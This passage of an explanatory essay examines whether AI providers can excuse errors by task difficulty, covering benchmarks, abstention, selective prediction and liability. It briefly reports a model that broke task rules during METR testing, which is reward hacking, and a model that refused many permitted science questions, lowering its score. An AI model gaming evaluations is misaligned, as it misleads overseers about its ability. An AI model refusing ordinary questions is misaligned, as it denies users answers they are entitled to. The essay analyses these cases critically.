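The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made much less difference. People bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could well be chance (*p* = 0.161). The gap did not widen with more errors. Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy diagrams put people off at least as much as two extra errors on hard ones, give or take five cents. The bids supported this for three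 easy errors against five hard ones, but narrowly failed to for one against three.

Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to hurt the tool more than hard ones, as the earlier studies suggested. Their results contradict those studies less than they first appear to. A questionnaire before and after the task showed that easy errors lowered people's expectations of AI's performance more than hard ones did (*p* = 0.036), the same direction that Papenmeier and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux had found. The bids may have been too coarse a measure to show the change. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the true gap could be about three cents, which is half the effect of going from one error to five. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Participants could also see which diagrams had failed, so hard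 errors couldn't go unnoticed as they did with the laptops and jackets.

The bids also suggest that participants adjusted only partly to the error rates they were shown, even with money at stake, which weakens the hope that publishing a rate will be enough. Someone who took the displayed rates at face value and cared only about the average payout would bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents from the best tool to the worst. The actual drop was 6 cents, from $0.27 to $0.21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and they may have doubted their ability to do it. But if those doubts had lowered every bid in the same proportion, a bid of $0.27 for the best tool would imply a bid of $0.15 for the worst, 6 cents less than participants actually bid.

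### Why reliance doesn't settle what is acceptable

Experiments like these can identify which errors drive users away and which notices help them choose well. They can't establish that an error rate is acceptable, because people may keep using a service only because they haven't noticed its mistakes or have nothing better to use. In the diagram experiment, a failure cost the participant a few cents, so a bid of $0.21 for a tool that fails half the time is weak evidence about whether a hospital should use a similarly unreliable one.

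Treating users' reactions as the standard would also reward the wrong improvements. Going by the results of Papenmeier and colleagues, a provider could raise the perceived accuracy of its service from 66% to 78% without removing any mistakes, by moving them to questions that users can't judge. A user may well notice a wrong answer about the capital of Australia, but probably won't notice one about whether two medicines are safe together, and may be harmed by it. Papenmeier and colleagues mention a questionnaire by Kay and others that measures the "acceptability of accuracy". It is useful for predicting whether people will adopt a system, but that doesn't settle whether they should have to put up with its errors.

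### People who never saw the notice

Even a perfect notice reaches only the person who reads it. A shopkeeper whom a search overview falsely calls a fraudster didn't run the search or see the notice. The customer who did see it can't accept the damage to his reputation on his behalf, even if she accepts the risk of being misinformed. The same is true of a feverish child whose father asks a chatbot about doses, or a patient whose nurse does.

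A notice could still protect these people indirectly if it led users to check before acting, but the users have much less to lose. A customer who reads that a shop is run by a fraudster can go to the one next door, and verifying the claim would take more time than the purchase is worth to her. Her decision may be sensible for her, but the shopkeeper still loses the sale. Better warnings can't do much about that, so the provider has to justify the risk to the shopkeeper on other grounds.

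### When every answer needs checking

Defenders can point out that the usual wording asks people to check *important* information, which leaves them free to accept the rest. This is reasonable where users know what is important, but sometimes they are asking because they don't. Someone who asks how long home-made garlic oil keeps may be thinking only of flavour, unaware that garlic stored in oil at room temperature can cause botulism. A wrong answer would also leave out the risk that makes it important to check.

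The remaining option is to check every answer, which defeats the purpose of the service. Agarwal and Sen describe the promise behind AI Overviews as saving users the time it takes to go through several websites. Suppose a user can read an overview in 10 seconds and would need 60 to find the answer from the links. If she checks every overview against the links, each search takes 70 seconds, which is longer than if she had ignored the overview. If the service marks one answer in ten as doubtful and she checks only those, the average is 16 seconds. With only a general warning, she can't tell which answers to check, so she has to give up either the promised time savings or the protection of checking. A company that advertises the 10-second search knows that few people will spend 70 seconds, and it can't reasonably blame users for not checking.

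## Whether the failed tasks were hard, and how error and difficulty are measured

Automated services sometimes get questions wrong that aren't hard. Google's overview missed Yo-Yo Ma's induction even though the website it linked to listed him. So when a provider blames its errors on difficulty, someone has to check that the questions were hard, using a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the service's errors. If the only evidence that a question is hard is that the service got it wrong, every error will count as an error on a hard question.

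### Ability minus difficulty

Psychologists developed item response models to score exams, and AI researchers now use them too. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 88% if ability is 2 units higher than difficulty, and to 99% if it is about 4.6 units higher.

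Researchers estimate these numbers by giving the same questions to many people or systems. A computer then adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the model's predictions fit the results as closely as possible. A question that even strong test-takers miss gets a high difficulty. One provider's failures barely affect that figure, because everyone else's results count too. The fitted model also predicts how many errors a service should make at each level of difficulty. If it predicts 8 errors on 800 easy questions and the service makes 40, difficulty doesn't explain the other 32.

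Some versions multiply the gap by another number, the question's discrimination. When this number is large, success drops from nearly certain to nearly impossible over a narrow range of difficulty. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a high jumper who clears every bar up to two metres and fails above that height. Knowing the jumper's limit is much more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures. The provider of the predictable system also has a weaker excuse for its errors, since a provider that knows the system's limit can foresee failures above it.

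These estimates of difficulty still depend on who took the test. If all the test-takers are language models, a question that most of them get wrong will count as hard even if most children could answer it. To avoid depending on which systems got a question wrong, Prunty and colleagues have a language model rate each question against written descriptions of 18 mental capabilities, such as working memory. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't need the capability, and 5 means it needs a level that few people have.

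### How long the task takes a person

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt software tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt has less effect. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

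log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. This is an item response model that uses human time to stand in for difficulty. A more able agent has a higher *α*, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon is much shorter for an 80% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both figures from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026.

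| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The file has no figures for newer models. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has few tasks of that length. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

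Most consequential services need to be right more than 80% of the time. Raising Mythos Preview's success rate from 50% to 80% means halving the task length about two and a half times. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, going from 50% to 99% would take just over eight halvings, leaving tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result, so this extrapolation is only a rough illustration. But it suggests how a provider could truthfully advertise a system that completes two-day tasks even though customers can't depend on it for five-minute ones.

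The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A provider therefore can't show that a task was hard for its system by pointing out that it would take a person half an hour instead of two minutes.

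Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore doesn't mean that the agent had an even chance on each task.

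The human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a particular failure was excusable.

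METR's original tasks also had answers that a program could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

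### How the mix of questions sets the headline rate

Suppose a service is right on 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. On a test with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, it gets 8 easy questions and 80 hard ones wrong and scores 91.2%. On a test with 500 of each, it gets 5 easy questions and 200 hard ones wrong and scores 79.5%. Its provider could report any score from 60% to 99% by changing only the mix of questions.

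A worse service can also get a better score. One that is right on 97% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones would score about 94.7% on a test with 950 easy questions and 50 hard ones. If people trust a service more and start asking it harder questions, its error rate will rise even though it answers every kind of question as well as before.

The overall score doesn't show whether the errors were on hard questions either. The table compares how the first service and another with the same overall score did on the 800 easy and 200 hard questions.

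| Service | Errors on 800 easy questions | Errors on 200 hard questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 8 | 80 | 91.2% |
| 91.2% right on both | about 70 | about 18 | 91.2% |

Hard questions accounted for 80 of the first provider's 88 errors, but only 18 of the second provider's. To honestly blame its errors on difficulty, a provider would have to publish separate results for easy and hard questions, and use a measure of difficulty that it didn't choose after seeing the errors.

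Oumi's figure of 91% for AI Overviews has this gap. An earlier model working from memory had failed to answer its questions correctly, but some may be easy with the right web page open. METR (2026) wrote that enlarging its set of tasks in January had highlighted the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. For an answer service, the natural choice is the questions people ask it, with separate figures for the subjects where errors do the most harm.

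### Questions that are easy for people

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable", Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of language models on written tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder, as those who excuse errors on hard tasks assume. But even the strongest models got some easy questions wrong.

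Those models are now several generations old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent ones on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote each original question so that a failure would look absurd, and used it only if at least one of five leading models had failed it. They also required at least three out of four people to solve it using only pen and paper, which typically took about a minute. They then added three variants of each question with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

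Each model answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The five best averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That version was failed in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three had 11 failures combined.

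Most of the models could answer the other three versions, so their providers can't excuse the failure by saying that this kind of task is beyond current systems. But the fourth version was hard for nearly all of them, so a provider could truthfully say that most rivals would have failed too. A person looking at the four versions would see no reason to trust any one answer less than the others.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model sorted the errors by cause, and a second model assigned the same cause 84% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

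Some of the other errors depended on how much computing the models used. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A provider that chose the low setting to save money couldn't blame most of the extra arithmetic mistakes on the task's difficulty. It would have a better excuse for the miscounted mugs, because the high setting would have prevented few of those mistakes.

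How hard people find a task also seems to have become a worse guide to where models fail. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and that counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The reversal may be weaker in everyday use, because the researchers looked for questions that models fail. Models still get some easy written questions wrong, but the nine best models got 83% to 97% of the text-only groups right on the 16-answer test.

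For the same reason, the best models' 2% to 4% error rates do not estimate how often they fail on ordinary questions. People also get some of these "easy for people" questions wrong. The human testers got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on a single try, and nobody checked whether people would answer all four versions correctly every time.

### What counts as an error

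Two reviewers of the same answers can report very different error rates. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the difference can be for AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recording or transcript of the consultation. Its August 2026 census covered 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations.

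A language model searched the notes for errors and flagged 5,898 candidates as important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 candidates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error.

Many of the mistakes are hard to blame on a difficult task. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug. No method could have recovered the real name, but the scribe could have left it blank.

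Fox and colleagues then had one of the reviewing models reassess all 1,295 candidate errors from a sample of 115 notes. The original instruction was to reject a candidate whenever that was defensible. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record. With the same model and evidence, the share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes flagged as containing an error rose from 28% to 97%. The choice of reviewer also mattered. Under the original instruction, the other company's model flagged 55% of the notes, compared with 28% for the first model.

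Fox and colleagues don't treat either end of this range as the true rate. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about what a note is for. The strict panel upheld only 4% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Misplaced text might not matter to the doctor who wrote the note, but it could matter a great deal to a colleague who reads only the allergies section.

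Two clinicians' judgments suggest that the strict panel was too forgiving. Without knowing the panel's verdicts, they reviewed 13 candidate errors that the panel had considered important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. They also accepted nearly everything else they reviewed, so this evidence is fairly weak.

The standard also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld was four and a half times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the highest share was only 1.2 times the lowest, and two of the scribes switched places in the ranking. A hospital's choice between those two could therefore depend on how strict its reviewers were.

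The share of notes with an upheld error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sets of consultations, so a different mix would have changed the overall figure. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which might have supplied names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

METR had a similar problem with software tasks. In June 2026, it tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that broke the rules on some of them (METR, 2026). Counting those attempts as successes instead of failures made the model's time horizon more than twenty times as long, and METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

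An error rate therefore means little without the test, the mix of questions and the definition of an error. Suppose a hospital's contract requires 70% of a scribe's notes to be free of errors but doesn't define an error. In Fox and colleagues' sample, 72% of the notes would pass under the strict review and less than 4% under the lenient one. The same notes could meet the contract or badly breach it, depending on the review. To prevent this, the contract would have to specify the consultations, the information the scribe receives and the instructions the reviewers follow. If the supplier also wanted to use difficulty as an excuse, it would have to agree in advance which consultations were hard.

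## Whether the system could have declined to answer

The AI scribe that named a patient "Gemzar" could have left the space blank, and many other errors blamed on a hard task can be answered the same way. Even when a provider can't get its system to answer a question correctly, it may easily be able to prevent a wrong answer by letting the system decline.

The provider cannot use "ought implies can" to excuse errors, because the system can always decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, rejects the claim that hallucinations, or confident false statements, are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a system can decline the right questions only if something distinguishes them from the rest, and declining a question it would have answered correctly deprives the user of that answer.

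### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper that OpenAI's article summarises, describes a test of the language model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to some false statements even if everything in the text is true. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as true if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. If the sorter often fails, the model must assign substantial probability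 to falsehoods, so it will sometimes write them. The rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

Sorting fails when there is no pattern to learn. Spelling follows rules, but nothing about a stranger's name reveals their birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from *s*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Facts that appear once indicate how many others the text leaves out altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the result is

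error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the two middle terms come to about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model will get at least 18% wrong.

This theorem describes a model after the first stage of training, which tends to keep *δ* small, so a provider who cites it as proof that errors are unavoidable has misread it. Later training can make the model say "I don't know" far more often than would be expected from its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could combine a calculator with a list of known answers to build a program that never hallucinates, provided it declined to answer anything else.

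Other errors come from using a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step, correctly counted one. A provider that used V3 when R1 was available could hardly excuse the error by saying the question was hard.

### How tests treat a blank

Later training ought to teach models to decline to answer when they are unsure, but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, guessing never lowers the score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance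 might still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers also train models on such problems, and a response without the right number scores nothing, whether it is a wild guess or an honest refusal.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, the trivia test that Oumi later used on Google, show the effect. The older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. The newer model still declined too rarely to be reliable, since 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong.

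Kalai and colleagues would correct the scoring by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model needs before it should answer. With *t* at 0.5, the penalty is one point, so in every hundred questions o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A program that declined every question would score 0, more than either model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test's instructions to include *t*, just as the instructions for some human exams include the deduction for wrong answers. They also want the change made to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if developers compete on everything else.

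A few tests now score a wrong answer below no answer. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models 6,000 hard questions in subjects such as law and health, without search tools, and told them that no answer was better than a wrong one. A model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have placed fourth. This is a flaw in the scoring, but it also reflects badly on the other 33 models, which gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

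Leading models have since improved greatly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a revised test, launched in October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46. Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, Carbon's answers would be worth about 40 points per hundred questions and Fable 5.1's about −20. Both would probably do better with search tools.

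The incentive to guess is now weaker but remains. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding wrong answers makes up 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions on which a blank still counts the same as a mistake.

### A score, a cut-off and a curve

Selective prediction is the technique of answering only some questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should refuse to classify. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with extending it to deep neural networks in 2017.

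The system first produces an answer and a confidence score. The score might be the probability the model assigned to its own words, or a rating the model gives its answer after checking it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses agreement among several attempts at the same question, on the theory that a model making up a birthday will make up a different one next time.

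The provider then picks a cut-off, and the system gives the answers that score above it and declines the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. If every mistake counts equally, selective risk is the error rate. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage as the cut-off moves from lenient to strict. The error rate falls quickly as coverage falls if the score is good, but stays flat if the score is useless, because declining questions at random leaves the same proportion of wrong answers among the rest.

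A confidence score doesn't need to be well calibrated to be useful for deciding when a system should decline to answer. If a model gave 99% confidence to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones, it would be badly overconfident, but declining to answer below 98% confidence would prevent every mistake.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much the choice of confidence score can matter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small model Qwen-7B could answer less than 1% of them if its error rate had to stay at 10% and its confidence came from the average probability of its words. When the model checked its own answers instead, it could answer 46%. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. When the system answered 80% of those questions, self-checking cut the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and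 a different probability score did better, at 37.5%.

Providers can also make a system look more reliable by having it answer fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods when they answer the same share of questions. The error rates of OpenAI's two models can't be compared fairly, because the newer model answered 48% of the questions and o4-mini answered 99%. The newer model had the lower error rate, but o4-mini might have matched it if a cut-off had removed its least confident answers.

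### What declining saves and what it loses

The service from the last section that is right on 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones makes 88 mistakes on a test with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. If it could identify and decline every hard question, it would make only 8 mistakes, but it would also withhold 120 correct answers.

No real detector is perfect. Suppose one catches three-quarters of the hard questions and wrongly flags 5% of the easy ones. The service then makes about 8 mistakes on the 760 easy questions it answers and 20 on the 50 hard ones.

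| Policy | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 912 | 88 | 8.8% |
| Decline every hard question | 800 | 792 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Decline what the detector flags | 810 | about 782 | about 28 | 3.4% |

The imperfect detector removes about 60 of the 88 mistakes without making the service better at answering. If the provider could have used such a detector and didn't, the difficulty of the questions is a poor excuse for those 60. It may still excuse some of the other 28.

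With the detector, users also lose about 130 right answers, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. That is likely for drug doses but not for pub quizzes, where answering everything may be the better policy and needs no excuse.

### Setting the cut-off from test results

A provider can choose the cut-off by testing the system on held-out data (questions with known answers that nobody used to build the system). The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each possible cut-off, then estimates how high the true rate could plausibly be, given the sample size. The provider picks the most lenient cut-off whose upper estimate is below the limit.

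Suppose the provider wants 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 5%. If 500 held-out answers clear a cut-off and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper bound on the true rate is about 3.4%, so the cut-off passes. If only 50 answers clear it and one is wrong, the observed rate is still 2%, but the upper bound is about 9%, so the cut-off fails. Even with no errors, the provider would need at least 59 answers to support a 5% limit and 299 to support a 1% limit.

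A provider that tries many cut-offs also has to use a stricter test for each, or one may pass by luck. The result holds only for questions like the ones in the sample. A cut-off chosen using last year's questions may fail on this year's, and an average error rate of 5% could include a much higher rate for people whose dialect the system mishears.

### Releasing answers without review

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) applied this kind of method in November to questions about company financial reports. One model, gpt-5.4-mini, wrote an answer, and a stronger one, gpt-6-luna, scored it from 0 to 1 and gave feedback. If the score reached the cut-off, the system would release the answer without human review. Otherwise the first model would revise it, and once the allowed rounds ran out, the question would go to a human expert. Cho and Sun recorded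 all ten rounds for each question, so they could work out which answers any combination of cut-off and round limit would have released.

They looked separately at 1,676 especially hard questions. A typical one might require finding the year in which a division sold the most products and then calculating how fast its sales of services grew that year. The table gives results for the 1,476 they used for calibration.

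| Cut-off | Rounds allowed | Answers released | Error rate among released answers | Left to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.7% | 13.46% | 68.3% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.9% | 14.44% | 37.1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 29.4% | 12.21% | 70.6% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.2% | 6.25% | 97.8% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.48% | 81.7% |

The error rate fell from 13.46% (63 of 468 released answers) at a cut-off of 0.90 to 1.48% (4 of 270) at 1.00, but the stricter rule also had ten rounds instead of one. With a single round, the cut-off of 1.00 would have released only 32 answers, 2 of them wrong. To reach the lower error rate, the system left 1,206 of the 1,476 questions to experts.

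Extra rounds were less useful at the lower cut-off. About a quarter of the answers that reached 0.90 only after the opening round were wrong. If a system keeps revising its answers until a checker accepts them, some of the accepted answers will contain errors the checker missed.

Cho and Sun did not allow enough evidence to establish in advance that the error rate would be below 5%, even though four mistakes in 270 answers looks well below that limit. They simulated an organisation that pays experts to judge a limited number of answers before choosing a rule. With 800 judgments and a 5% limit, none of the 30 possible rules passed in any of 30 trials, so every question went to an expert. With a 10% limit, a rule passed in 22 trials.

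On the full set of 8,495 questions, raising the number of judgments from 1,000 to 5,000 increased the average share of answers released from 2.5% to 24.2%, with about 1.2% of them wrong. A cruder rule, which released an answer after five scores in a row of at least 0.95, would have released three times as many answers (76.9%), with 5.7% wrong, just over the 5% limit. Cho and Sun tried only three cut-offs, so one between 0.95 and 1.00 might have met the limit while sending far fewer questions to experts.

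The experts in these trials were simulated too. Cho and Sun took the experts' verdicts from the benchmark's answers after correcting faults in the grading. They also ran the answering model with its reasoning turned off, and a stronger setting might have allowed more releases at the same error rate. Generating and scoring almost 89,000 answers cost about $317. Real experts would cost far more, but a provider could hardly claim that measuring how its errors vary with the cut-off was too expensive.

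### When the system can't tell

If the checker's scores were probabilities, at most 10% of the answers scoring 0.90 or more would have been wrong, but 13.46% were. A stricter cut-off can correct for this overconfidence only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Training may make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later one.

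Some questions are difficult in ways that neither the user nor the model can detect. In its daily tests of chatbots, Full Fact found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current and described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A question about voter ID looks easy, but if last year's rule appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, the model may repeat it confidently on every attempt. Neither its probabilities nor its consistency would then reveal a problem.

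The provider may still be able to recognize the difficulty. It knows that rules change and differ between Scotland and England, so it can have the system look up the current rule, ask where the user lives, or refer users to an official page for the whole topic. Navigation systems can warn pilots when a signal can't be trusted, and an answer service could warn users about subjects in which its information goes out of date. Difficulty is a better excuse if the provider had no reason to expect it, as when a model gets one version of a question wrong and the others right.

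### When a refusal does harm

Refusing too often can greatly lower a system's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refused many scientific questions because of Anthropic's safety policies, not because it was unsure of the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

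The difference between those scores also suggests that a refusal does less harm when the system passes the question to someone or something that can answer it. Cho and Sun's system does this by sending doubtful questions to an expert. Many users of a public chatbot have no expert available. Someone who asks at night whether a child has swallowed a dangerous amount of a medicine, and gets only "I can't answer that", may guess. Directing that person to a poisons helpline would be much better, and if there were no helpline, an answer marked as uncertain might be too.

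A system can often give a less specific answer instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of replying "sometime in autumn" when the exact date is in doubt. Google's overview could have said that its sources disagreed about whether Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986 or 1987, which would have been true and more useful than no answer. A provider that treats a full answer and a flat refusal as the only options will overstate how much it must withhold to avoid mistakes.

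### Why providers answer anyway

A company whose system declines more questions than its rivals' systems do risks looking less capable, as OpenAI's more cautious model would on a scoreboard that counts only right answers. Users may also think the system is less capable, since they notice every refusal but only some of the mistakes. This competition explains why a provider might set its cut-off too low, but the provider still chose the cut-off, and the difficulty of the questions had little to do with that choice.

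Changing the main benchmarks would relieve some of the pressure to answer, because a provider could then decline doubtful questions without falling in the rankings. Google needs that change less than most providers do. It already leaves overviews off most searches, and a user who doesn't get one still gets the ordinary links. The people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment hardly seemed to miss overviews, so showing fewer of the doubtful ones would probably do Google's users very little harm.

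## What courts have done with the plea that errors are unavoidable

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia held that OpenAI was not at fault for offering a chatbot that it knew would sometimes make things up. A year later, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews. Both courts considered the argument that nobody could operate such a service if they were liable for all its mistakes. The argument helped OpenAI win but did not help Google, mainly because the claimants asked for different things.

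### Fault, strict liability and orders to stop

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant fell short of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person or firm in that position. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so if a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler may have to pay for the injury even if its inspectors did everything inspectors can do.

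The choice between negligence and strict liability determines who pays for the errors that care can't prevent. Suppose again that a firm sells hospitals a drug-interaction service that is wrong 6% of the time, and that a review by pharmacists would have cut this to 1%. A patient who sues for negligence can blame the firm for skipping the review, but will probably lose if the pharmacists would have missed the error that harmed them. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that error too, if the service counted as a defective product. It could then recover the cost by charging hospitals more.

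Claimants may also want different remedies. Damages compensate for past harm, while an injunction orders someone to stop doing something or not to do it again. Courts will often grant an injunction without finding fault. For example, a neighbour whose tree roots are breaking your drain has to deal with them even if she planted the tree carefully.

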